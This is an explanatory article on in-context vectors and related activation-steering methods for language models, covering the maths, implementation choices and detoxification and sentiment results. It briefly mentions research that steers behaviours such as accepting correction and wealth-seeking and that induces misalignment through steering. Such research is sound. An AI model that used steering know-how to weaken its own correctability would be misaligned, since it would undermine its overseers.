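# In-context vectors built from contrastive demonstration pairs

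## Learning from examples and steering by adding a vector

An in-context vector (ICV) is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal states while it writes, to change the tone, style or safety of the text. They compute it from paired examples, such as a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced the method in 2023, when several teams found ways to replace part of a prompt with a vector. Understanding the method requires knowing how a model stores what it has read, what examples in a prompt do, and what resources they use.

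### Hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in much of the steering research, has 32 layers and seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each layer, the model represents each token by a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In Llama 2 7B the list has 4,096 entries, so a hidden state is a point, or equivalently an arrow from the origin, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

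A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is a token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a component called a multilayer perceptron. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. The perceptron works on each position separately and behaves somewhat like a lookup in the model's stored knowledge. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last value of that sum.

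Steering depends on this additive design. Because each component adds its output to a shared sum, an experimenter can also add a vector of the right length at some layer. The layers above then process the altered sum as they would any other.

### Examples in the prompt, and what they cost

In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model continues with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't say that the task is to name a colour, but the two demonstrations (worked examples, each with an input and the desired output) are enough to establish it. Without them, the prompt is just "Corn →", which doesn't show what the arrow means. Researchers call a prompt without demonstrations zero-shot.

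Demonstrations take up room in the context window, the text a model can process at once, and small windows used to limit how many would fit. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes that GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, whereas later models such as GPT-4o accept up to 128,000, enough for hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. *MILO* (2026) gives a figure of 10 million for Gemini models and identifies memory and computing, rather than window size, as the difficulty.

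Attention compares each token with all those before it, so the work grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. To avoid repeating that work for every new word, models keep a cache of two vectors per token at each layer. For Llama 2 7B, that is about 262,000 numbers for each token of the demonstrations. An ICV needs only one vector per layer, about 131,000 numbers in total, however many examples were used to build it. The formulas behind this comparison come from *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a rival way of compressing demonstrations.

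Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared prompts containing eight demonstrations with prompts containing none. Adding the demonstrations increased the prompt from 69 tokens to 1,602, the computation from 3,180 to 29,350 billion arithmetic operations, and the cache from 25 to 216 megabytes. Reusing the cache from one query to the next avoids much of the computation, but the cache still takes up memory and the delay does not disappear. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that, on a logic task, prompts with 150 examples remained markedly slower than prompts with eight even with caching, probably because each newly written token must still attend to the whole stored context.

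The other problem with demonstrations is that results depend on which ones a user picks and in what order. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) reviews cases where order alone changed accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report smaller effects from more recent measurements. They drew ten sets of examples for each task, put each set in ten different orders, and tested models of up to 27 billion weights as well as GPT-5 nano. Reordering the same examples produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.0 percentage points, and swapping in different examples about 2.3. These figures don't contradict the larger ones, since a standard deviation doesn't measure the worst case. The typical effect was modest for these models and tasks, but it is awkward to deal with because an order that worked well on one dataset did no better than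 a random order on another.

Computing an ICV treats the example pairs as an unordered set, so their order does not affect the vector, but the choice of pairs still does.

### Directions that stand for properties

The usual explanation for why adding a vector has an intelligible effect comes from a finding about word embeddings, the vectors with which language models represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman". So there is, at least approximately, one direction for gender, and moving a masculine noun along it gives its feminine counterpart. For hidden states, the idea is that how far a state extends along a direction (its projection) measures how much of a property is present, and that pushing the state further along that direction produces more of the property.

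This claim is empirical, and it holds in some cases and fails in others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both sides. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In language models, researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning, and for the relation between a country and its capital. They have not found one for the relation between a company and its chief executive, which appear together less often in text. The days of the week lie on a circle, so no single shift can represent "the next day", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

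The survey also distinguishes between reading a property from the hidden state with a simple linear formula and changing that property in the output by adding a vector. A well-known mathematical argument connects the two, but it covers only the last layer, and most steering happens in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a statement about a direction has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, definition of the property and set of test data. This is a reason to test each steering vector by its effect on the output.

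The operation itself takes one line:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is its strength, a number the experimenter sets. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give a very simple example in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They run a model on the word "Love" and again on the word "Hate", record the hidden states at one layer, and subtract the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. They then give the model the opening "I hate you because" and, without changing its weights, add the difference to its hidden states as it processes the prompt. The model continues with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", whereas without the vector it continues with an insult.

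A negative strength pushes the output in the opposite direction, and a strength of zero gives back the original model. Beyond some strength the text deteriorates, and that limit has to be found by trial and error. The method usually needs less data than retraining, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds very little computation when the model runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes the method's appeal to these advantages, though the paper is mostly about how often the method falls short.

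### Where the vector comes from

Methods differ mostly in how they obtain $v$, and two families matter for judging ICVs.

The first family of methods contrasts opposed texts. Turner and colleagues use one pair of prompts. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues describe in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), uses hundreds. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one for a behaviour such as flattering the user and one for its opposite. The researchers subtract one hidden state from the other at the answer letter and average the differences over all pairs, so that the peculiarities of single questions cancel out. They then add the average at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. ICVs also belong to this family, but they use the principal direction of the differences,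 which is the direction along which the sum of their squared projections is largest, and add a segment of it at every layer. All these methods use the whole hidden state without identifying which parts of the model produce the difference.

Methods in the second family start from an ordinary prompt with demonstrations and aim to extract the model's representation of the task. The most direct version is the task vector of Hendel and colleagues. They give the model demonstrations of a task, such as naming colours, followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the hidden state of the final arrow at a middle layer. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the saved one. They use a dummy query so that the saved state contains no information about the real one. On simple tasks with one-token answers, this method reached around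 80 to 90% of the accuracy achieved with full demonstrations.

Function vectors take more steps to build. Todd and colleagues take prompts whose demonstrations lead the model to the right answer and average each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task and the right answer becomes less likely. They insert the saved average for one head at a time into the shuffled prompt and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. The average increase over many prompts and tasks is the head's causal effect. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-ranking heads (10 in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B). The researchers add it to the hidden state of the last token about a third of the way through the model's layers, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J.

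These heads appear to matter for in-context learning in general. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled them in twelve models, and accuracy with demonstrations fell much further than when they disabled other heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) applies the recipe to newer models, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, choosing the heads separately for each task and using up to 80 of them.

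A task vector replaces a hidden state, while a function vector is added to one. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) suggest in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* that this difference may explain why task vectors worked better than function vectors at later layers in their tests. Replacement removes whatever the earlier layers computed at that position, while addition leaves it in place, where it can interfere with the added vector. ICVs are also added, so the same interference could affect them.

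### Behavioural and mapping tasks

The two families were developed on different kinds of task, so their published results were hard to compare until Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested ICVs and function vectors on the same tasks in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*. They sort the tasks into two groups.

A behavioural task asks for a general change of tone, style or safety, such as rewriting a toxic sentence politely or continuing a negative review positively. No answer key can list every acceptable output, so researchers score the results with a classifier, a separate program trained to recognise, for example, positive sentiment.

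A mapping task has one correct output for each input. For example, the model might have to name a country's capital ("France" to "Paris") or a word's opposite ("old" to "young"). Brumley and colleagues call these functional tasks and score them by whether the model's first word matches the answer key. Sorting news stories under four fixed headings is also a mapping task, since each story has one correct label.

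The distinction between these tasks is not perfectly sharp. Brumley and colleagues count finding a synonym as a mapping task, although most words have several synonyms and the answer key accepts only one. But the distinction reflects a difference in how the vectors are built. The function-vector method ranks attention heads using the probability of a correct answer, and a question about a capital has one, such as "Paris", while a sentence can be rewritten politely in many ways. The contrastive method needs only two texts that differ in the desired respect, and such pairs are easy to collect for toxic and polite sentences. One can also pair "France" with "Paris", but then the vector has to represent a relation between two words rather than a quality that one text has and the other lacks.

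## How an in-context vector is computed and added

An ICV is computed from pairs of texts in the same way whether the pairs differ in politeness or link countries to their capitals. This account relies on later papers that restate and re-implement the method of Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou. Most of the formulas are the ones Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) use in *SAFEMATH* to steer models that solve maths problems. They describe *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), a framework that changes both a model's weights and its hidden states, as the technique closest to their own.

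### From two sentences to a difference vector

Suppose the goal is a more formal style. One contrastive pair might be "Gotta run, talk later." and "I must leave now, but we can speak later." A researcher runs the model on each sentence separately and keeps only the hidden states of the last token, here the full stop, at every layer.

The last token is the natural choice because each token in these models attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can contain information about the whole sentence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on models that describe images by the same four researchers who wrote the ICV paper, gives this reason.

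Next, the researcher joins the saved states end to end. If the model has $L$ layers and each hidden state has $d$ entries, this gives one long vector $H$ with $L \times d$ entries, which is 131,072 in Llama 2 7B. With $x$ for the unwanted text and $y$ for the wanted one, the difference vector is

$$\Delta = H_y - H_x$$

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sentences share, such as the topic of leaving and talking later. It leaves the change of style, but also every other difference between them, such as the formal sentence's greater length. If every formal text in the collection ended in a full stop and every informal one in an exclamation mark, the vector would encode the difference in punctuation along with the style, and punctuation would show most in the hidden state of the last token.

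The researcher repeats these steps for $k$ pairs, where $k$ is usually small. Brumley and colleagues describe the original procedure as using five pairs, and the work on images uses 50. Basu and colleagues build each safety pair by following the same harmful question with a harmful answer in one text and a safe answer in the other, so the question appears on both sides of the subtraction.

### Finding the principal direction

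The $k$ difference vectors will not agree exactly, since each also reflects the wording of its own pair. The method summarises them by a single direction $v$, which it chooses to maximise

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(v^\top \Delta_i\right)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v\| = 1$$

The product $v^\top \Delta_i$ is the projection of a difference vector onto $v$. The formula squares these projections and averages them. Without the condition on the length of $v$, doubling $v$ would quadruple this average, so there would be no maximum. Basu and colleagues leave the condition out of their printed formula, but their solution requires it.

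An example with two entries instead of 131,072 illustrates the formula. Suppose the difference vectors are $\Delta_1 = (3, 1)$ and $\Delta_2 = (3, -1)$, which have the same first entry and opposite second entries. Along $(1, 0)$ both projections are 3, so the average squared projection is 9. Along $(0, 1)$ the projections are 1 and −1, so the average is 1. Along the direction of $\Delta_1$ the average is 8.2. The maximum is at $(1, 0)$, the direction of the part that the two differences share.

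The general argument takes a few lines. The average can be written as $v^\top M v$, where

$$M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top$$

This is a symmetric matrix, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of length one, directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Call the stretching factors $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Any $v$ is a mixture $c_1u_1 + c_2u_2 + \dots$ whose squared coefficients add up to one. Substituting this mixture gives

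$$v^\top M v = \mu_1 c_1^2 + \mu_2 c_2^2 + \dots \le \mu_1$$

The sum is a weighted average of the stretching factors, so it cannot exceed the largest factor, and it equals that factor when all the weight is on $u_1$. The best $v$ is therefore $u_1$, the principal direction of the difference vectors.

For Llama 2 7B the matrix $M$ would have about 17 billion entries, but nobody needs to write it down. Rearranging $Mv = \mu_1 v$ shows that the solution is a weighted sum of the difference vectors,

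$$v = \frac{1}{k\mu_1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(v^\top \Delta_i\right)\Delta_i$$

so with five pairs a program only has to find five weights, which it can do from the 25 products of the differences with one another. The weights also reveal a property of the method. Each difference vector counts in proportion to its own projection onto $v$, so one pair with an unusually large difference can pull the whole vector towards itself. With a single pair there is nothing to summarise, and $v$ is just that pair's difference scaled to length one.

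The method joins all layers before it looks for the direction, so the squared lengths of the 32 segments add up to one. A layer where the two kinds of text differ a lot gets a longer segment than a layer where they hardly differ. The image paper instead writes the direction separately for each layer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises another well-known steering method that also works layer by layer, forming the difference vectors at one layer and finding their principal direction before moving to the next. Each layer then gets a vector of the same length, however much the texts differ there.

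### The sign of the vector

The formula squares each projection, so it gives the same value for $v$ and $-v$. In the example, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ both score 9, even though one makes text more formal and the other makes it less formal.

The objective only finds a direction along which the wanted and unwanted texts lie far apart, although Basu and colleagues motivate it as a way of bringing hidden states closer to the wanted texts and further from the unwanted ones. It would give a high score even to pairs that contradict each other. If someone entered half the pairs the wrong way round, so that the differences were $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, the principal direction would still be horizontal, but the plain average of the differences would be zero, which would reveal a problem.

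Their formulas do not include a rule for choosing the sign of $v$. The simplest rule is to average the difference vectors and reverse $v$ if its projection onto the average is negative. When the layers are joined, the sign is chosen once for the whole vector. A method that works layer by layer has to choose a sign at every layer, and a wrong choice at one layer would counteract the steering at neighbouring layers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which builds vectors from several principal directions, lists aligning their signs as a separate step.

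### Whether to subtract the mean first

A less visible choice is whether to centre the difference vectors by subtracting their mean from each one before finding the principal direction. Standard principal component analysis, the statistical procedure for finding such directions, does this. Centring is harmless or helpful in most uses, where the interest is in how data points vary. Here it can remove the direction that the differences share, which is what the researcher wants.

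In the example, the mean of $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ is $(3, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, whose principal direction is $(0, 1)$. This removes the shift to the right that both pairs share, so the vector now represents the one way in which they differ. The sign rule no longer helps, because the projection of the mean onto $(0, 1)$ is zero. With exactly two pairs, the centred direction is always parallel to the difference between their two difference vectors.

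The following identity, with $\bar\Delta$ for the mean of the difference vectors, shows how the two versions are related:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v^\top\Delta_i)^2 = (v^\top\bar\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(v^\top(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)\right)^2$$

The first term on the right is larger for directions closer to the shared shift, and the second is larger for directions along which the pairs vary more. The method maximises the sum of both terms without centring, but only the second term with it.

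Leaving out the centring is therefore safer, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. For the differences $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, the shared shift $(1, 0)$ scores 1 and the disagreement along $(0, 1)$ scores 9, so the uncentred principal direction is $(0, 1)$, which is orthogonal to the shift. Liu and colleagues explain in the image paper that they use principal component analysis to remove noise from particular examples. This works only when the shared part of the differences is larger than the part specific to each pair; otherwise the procedure keeps the noise.

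Published descriptions of ICVs do not make clear whether the differences are centred. The objective in SAFEMATH does not include centring, but Basu and colleagues then write that they apply principal component analysis to the differences, which usually includes it. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the ICV as the first principal component of the difference in layer activations, which fits either version. A program could also centre the differences, find the direction and then add the mean back, which would restore the shared shift and give $(3, 1)$ in the first example.

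Papers on other steering methods specify their procedures, which differ. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* stacks the differences and centres them. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) instead centres the hidden states themselves, subtracting the common mean of all wanted and unwanted states, and then finds the direction in which the states vary most. The wanted states end up on one side of the origin and the unwanted ones on the other, so centring preserves the shift between them as variation. However, if the texts vary more in topic than in the property of interest, the principal direction follows the topic.

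Centring the differences between paired texts can delete the concept the vector is meant to capture. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad tested a function that does this centring in repeng, an open-source library for steering vectors. The wanted text was always the same prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", and only the contrasting text changed, so the mean of the differences was the concept and centring removed it. At every layer, the resulting direction was identical to the main direction of variation among the contrasting texts alone. It was also unstable: when bamdad computed it from each half of the data, the two results had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.98 for the plain mean.

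ICV pairs normally vary on both sides, and bamdad makes no claim about that case. But safety pairs could come close to the case that fails if every harmful question received nearly the same refusal. The same post also reports that, for hidden states with more than 500 entries, the library found the principal direction with a randomized method without a fixed seed, so the same input gave a different vector each time. The difference was too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90.

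### The principal direction compared with the plain mean

Many researchers prefer to avoid these complications by simply averaging the difference vectors, as contrastive activation addition does. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* adopts the mean as the simpler and well-supported option, and *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established way to construct a steering vector. The mean has an unambiguous sign and weights every pair equally. It also doesn't depend on how the texts are paired, because the mean of the differences equals the mean of the wanted states minus the mean of the unwanted ones. Re-pairing the same texts at random would leave the mean unchanged but could alter the principal direction, since badly matched pairs add variation unrelated to style.

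The most direct comparison comes from Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They start from what steering is supposed to do at a given layer, which is to move the hidden state of an unwanted text to that of its wanted partner by adding the same vector every time. The average squared error of such a shift $v$ is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\Delta_i - v\|^2 = \|\bar\Delta - v\|^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta\|^2$$

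The last term does not contain $v$, so the error is smallest when $v$ equals the mean. The uncentred principal direction instead gives the best fit when each difference may use its own multiple of $v$. During steering, however, the experimenter uses one strength for every input, which is the situation that Im and Li's theorem describes.

The theorem is about distances between hidden states at one layer and doesn't establish that a smaller distance gives better output. Im and Li tested this on a chat version of Llama with seven behaviours, including refusing requests, accepting correction and seeking wealth. Each multiple-choice question had two options, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite. They took every vector from layer 13, added it there, and used separate validation questions to choose each method's multiplier from values between 0.5 and 3. Averaged over the seven behaviours,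 the model chose the intended answer 75% of the time with the mean and 53% with the principal direction of the differences. The mean did better on all seven, with the widest gap on self-awareness, at 80% against 32%.

This evidence is weaker for ICVs than it looks. Im and Li define the principal direction by the variance of the differences, and they point out that it doesn't exist when all the differences are equal. That is true only if the differences are centred first. Without centring, the method would recover their shared direction exactly.

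They also scaled the principal directions to length one but left the mean at its natural length, so with multipliers of at most 3 the principal directions may have been too weak to have much effect. They then compared the principal direction of the differences with that of the hidden states themselves. The average probability of the intended answer differed by less than half a percentage point between the two on every behaviour, as one would expect if neither vector affected the model much.

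Length is probably not the whole explanation, because in a plot of the hidden states for accepting correction, the wanted and unwanted states overlap along the principal direction but separate along the mean difference. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* corrects for length by scaling its combined principal directions to the length of the mean difference at each layer. A fair test for ICVs would scale an uncentred principal direction in the same way and compare it with the mean difference, adding each vector at all layers. Until someone runs that test, the case for the principal direction over the mean difference rests on the argument about noise, which the mathematics supports only under certain conditions.

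### Adding the vector and restoring the length

Once the researcher has $v$, the program cuts it back into $L$ segments of $d$ entries and adds each segment at its own layer:

$$h'_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell} + \lambda v_\ell$$

Here $h_{t,\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ is the strength. The method adds the same segment to every token in the prompt and the output, even though the vector is computed only from the last tokens of the example texts.

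Basu and colleagues then rescale each altered state to the length it had before:

$$h''_{t,\ell} = h'_{t,\ell}\cdot\frac{\|h_{t,\ell}\|}{\|h'_{t,\ell}\|}$$

Adding the steering vector $(2, 0)$ to a hidden state $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, gives $(5, 4)$, which has length 6.40. Multiplying the sum by 5/6.40 gives about $(3.90, 3.12)$, which has the original length of 5. The state now points closer to the steering direction, but rescaling has also reduced its second entry from 4 to 3.12, even though the steering vector's second entry is 0.

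According to Basu and colleagues, the rescaling is meant to keep the states close to the size that later parts of the model usually receive. In Llama models, every attention layer and perceptron already divides the hidden state by its overall size before using it, so their input would be the same with or without the rescaling. The rescaling instead affects the running sum, because if a state grew much longer, everything that later layers add to it would be relatively small. The image paper's formulas do not include rescaling, so not every method derived from this one uses the step.

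With rescaling, each further increase in strength adds less to the component along the steering direction and shrinks the other components more. The values below are for $h = (3, 4)$ and a steering direction of $(1, 0)$.

| Strength λ | Sum | After rescaling to length 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| 1 | (4, 4) | (3.54, 3.54) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (3.90, 3.12) |
| 10 | (13, 4) | (4.78, 1.47) |
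| 100 | (103, 4) | (5.00, 0.19) |

The first entry can never exceed 5. The second entry, which stands for whatever else the state contained, such as the meaning of the sentence so far, falls towards zero. At a very high strength, all hidden states at a given layer would be almost parallel regardless of the text, and the model would have little information for choosing a sensible next word. In practice, the output becomes repetitive well before that point.

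Implementations can differ from the formulas. The one in *Study on Incontext-Vector*, by fxnnxc, adds the in-context vector to the output of the multilayer perceptron before that output joins the running sum, so it restores the length of the perceptron's output rather than that of the hidden state. It scales both the vector and the output to length one before adding them, which removes the differences in length between segments. It adds the in-context vector at normal strength when the output already points towards the goal, and more strongly when the output points away, up to double if the two are exactly opposed. The shift therefore depends on the input instead of being a constant vector.

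### How strong the push should be

The strengths in language studies range from 0.0001 to 0.3. Li and colleagues searched for the best value on each of nine text-classification tasks, first at powers of ten from 0.0001 to 1, then more finely between 0.01 and 0.1. Six tasks did best at 0.02 and one at 0.01. The other two, which sort texts by topic, did best at 0.001 and at 0.0001, the smallest value tried. This suggests that on the last task, adding the vector at any meaningful strength lowered accuracy. Basu and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.3 for a Llama model trained on mathematics, and fxnnxc used 0.10 for sentiment and 0.12 for safer dialogue. The search in the image paper covered 0.1 to 1.0.

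Comparing these strengths across studies is risky because the same number can mean different things. In the formula above, $\lambda$ is an absolute amount, while in fxnnxc's code it is a fraction of the length of the vector being changed. For the vector $(3, 4)$ and the steering direction $(1, 0)$, a strength of 0.1 in that code turns the vector as far as a strength of 0.5 in the formula. For a vector ten times as long, the formula would need a strength of 5. The scaling of $v$ also matters. If $v$ has length one over all 32 layers together, a typical segment has a length of about 0.18, and a strength of 0.02 adds only 0.0035 at each layer. If each segment has length one and the strength is relative, 0.02 adds 2% of the length of the vector being changed at each layer.

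Small additions can be enough because they accumulate across layers. The segment added at layer 1 is still in the running sum when the next segment is added at layer 2. The segment for layer 20 comes from the difference between two texts after 20 layers, which already includes any difference present after 19. Suppose that two texts differed by the same vector at all 32 layers. Ignoring the rescaling and how later layers respond to the additions, adding one thirty-second of that vector at each layer would reproduce the whole difference by the last layer, while adding all of it at each layer would add up to 32 times the difference.

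Brumley and colleagues varied the strength of the vector and found that noticeable steering often required a high value. The highest strength that still produced coherent text differed widely between tasks, so no single strength works for all of them. They also varied the number of demonstration pairs and selected the best vector for each task.

### Using fewer layers

The ICV method adds a vector at every layer of a model, whereas contrastive activation addition and function vectors usually use only one layer. Brumley and colleagues therefore tested whether ICVs need every layer. On Llama 2 7B, they added the vector only at the middle one, two or four layers. Steering was weaker in every case, on both behavioural and mapping tasks, and they note that Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou had found the same.

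Part of this loss may occur because adding the vector at one layer instead of all 32 applies much less total steering at the same strength. Increasing the strength at that single layer might recover some of the effect. A test that held total steering constant would separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the amount of steering.

Function vectors behaved differently in the same experiment. On mapping tasks, adding them at several layers lowered accuracy, and fluency began to collapse beyond two layers. On behavioural tasks, adding them at two middle layers raised performance by up to 21%. Brumley and colleagues infer that a broad change of tone or style may need a more invasive intervention than a precise mapping does. If so, adding ICVs at every layer suits the tasks researchers first used them for.

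### What it costs

Computing an ICV from $k$ pairs requires $2k$ runs of the model on short texts but no training. Afterwards, each new token requires one addition and one rescaling per layer. An ICV stores one vector per layer, compared with a single vector for task vectors and two per layer for the method of Li and colleagues.

Finding the strength takes more work. A researcher has to run the model on a set of test questions at each candidate strength, score the answers, and repeat the search for each new task or model. Besides the pairs used to compute the vector, the search needs examples with known answers or a classifier that can judge the output. Saying that an ICV needs only five examples leaves out these additional requirements.

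### Adding two vectors at once

Because the operation is an addition, an experimenter can combine two ICVs. Basu and colleagues wanted a model that solves maths problems correctly and also avoids repeating harmful content in its explanations. They computed a safety vector from pairs of harmful and safe answers. For a second vector, they paired correct solutions with wrong ones, which they produced by swapping addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. At each layer they add both:

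$$h'_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell} + \alpha\, v^{\text{maths}}_\ell + \beta\, v^{\text{safe}}_\ell$$

and then rescale once. The two strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are separate settings.

Because the state is rescaled to its original length, adding one vector can reduce the effect of another. Let the maths direction be $(1, 0)$ and the safety direction $(0, 1)$, and give each a strength of 2. The state $(3, 4)$ becomes $(5, 6)$, which rescales to about $(3.20, 3.84)$. The maths vector alone would have raised the first entry to 3.90. The second entry falls slightly below its starting value of 4, despite the added safety vector, because the maths direction now takes up a larger share of the fixed length. Some code combines vectors differently. For example, fxnnxc's version averages them, so each of two vectors is added at half its strength.

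The best combination of strengths is therefore hard to predict from the best strength of each vector alone, and Basu and colleagues tested four values for each vector, giving 16 combinations per model. For the Llama model trained on mathematics, accuracy improved when the maths vector was stronger than the safety vector, and was highest at strengths of 0.3 for maths and 0.1 for safety.

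## Removing toxicity and turning complaints into praise

An ICV is worth using only if it changes a model's output as intended and leaves the text readable. Brumley and colleagues compared ICVs with function vectors on both criteria, using detoxification and sentiment transfer. In detoxification, the model answers a toxic sentence with an inoffensive version of it, and in sentiment transfer, it follows a negative review with a positive one.

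### The data, the prompts and the judges

The toxic sentences came from ParaDetox, a collection that pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites by people. Brumley and colleagues kept only the sentences that GPT-4 rated most toxic and replaced the human rewrites with GPT-4's. They told GPT-4 to remove everything insulting, offensive or discriminatory and to change the message where necessary to make it more respectful. This gave 1,057 pairs. For sentiment transfer, they took 1,000 one-star reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. GPT-4 shortened each review to at most 25 words, then rewrote the short version as a positive review.

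GPT-4 wrote both sides of every review pair but only the polite side of each toxic pair. The subtraction keeps every difference between two texts, so the detoxification vector may partly represent how GPT-4's prose differs from that of internet commenters. The review pairs avoid this problem, and the word limit keeps their two sides similar in length.

At test time, the prompt was the letter Q, the toxic sentence or negative review, and the letter A, with no examples or instruction. Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou had added the word "Paraphrase:" in their tests, but Brumley and colleagues left it out to see the effect of the vector alone. Without an instruction to rewrite the text, an unsteered model may just as well reply to it or continue it. The unsteered scores therefore don't show how well the model could rewrite a sentence if asked.

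For detoxification, a safety classifier from ParlAI, a software library for dialogue research, estimated the probability that each output was unsafe. An output failed only if this probability was above 0.9, so doubtful cases passed. For reviews, a classifier called SiEBERT labeled each output as positive or not.

Most of the experiments used the chat version of Llama 2 7B. For detoxification, Brumley and colleagues also tested the pretrained version, which Meta had not trained to behave as an assistant. They followed the published method for function vectors and added the vectors at layer 11 of 32.

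### High scores and damaged text

ICVs beat function vectors on both tasks. On reviews, function vectors even made the model give fewer positive replies than it did without steering.

The most detailed figures are in an appendix and come from ICVs built with an unusual kind of pair. Both texts in a pair begin with the same toxic sentence or negative review, set out as a question. In the wanted text, the answer is the GPT-4 rewrite. In the unwanted text, it is a random string of one to five words. Brumley and colleagues had designed this question-and-answer format for mapping tasks. On the behavioural tasks it produced these results:

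| Task and steering | Desired behaviour (%) | Different words (%) | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification, unsteered | 67.2 | 83.2 | 3.49 |
| Detoxification, function vector | 40.5 | 82.1 | 3.06 |
| Detoxification, ICV | 96.2 | 47.4 | 2.74 |
| Sentiment, unsteered | 23.8 | 97.2 | 3.52 |
| Sentiment, function vector | 15.4 | 96.9 | 3.45 |
| Sentiment, ICV | 86.5 | 75.8 | 2.37 |

The ICV scores are far higher than the others, but the steered text was more repetitive. On detoxification, fewer than half the words in a typical steered output were distinct, compared with 83% without steering.

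Generation entropy also fell. It depends on how many different two-word and three-word sequences a text contains and how evenly it uses them. If the unit is bits, an entropy of 3.5 corresponds to about 11 equally common sequences, and 2.4 to about five. Both repetition and brevity lower entropy. One steered output, a reply to a complaint about a car rental, read "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" Ignoring punctuation, its seven pairs and six triples are all different, yet its entropy is only about 2.7. Part of the fall on reviews may therefore reflect shorter replies. But brevity alone can't explain the smaller share of different words, so the steered model must also have repeated itself.

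The car rental reply is the best of the samples that Brumley and colleagues print. In response to one toxic sentence, the steered model produced only line breaks and the label "A:" repeated several times. In response to another, it wrote a fragment beginning "However, the law" and then repeated it. Both outputs count as removing toxicity in the sense that they contain no toxic words, so a safety classifier would have no reason to flag them.

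To deal with such cases, Brumley and colleagues graded an output only if its entropy was above 2.0, and considered an ICV only if at least 60% of its outputs could be graded. Of four printed samples, only the car rental reply passed. The filter keeps broken text from counting as a success but also removes it from the total, so the 96.2% and 86.5% are shares of the graded outputs. The table omits the number of graded outputs.

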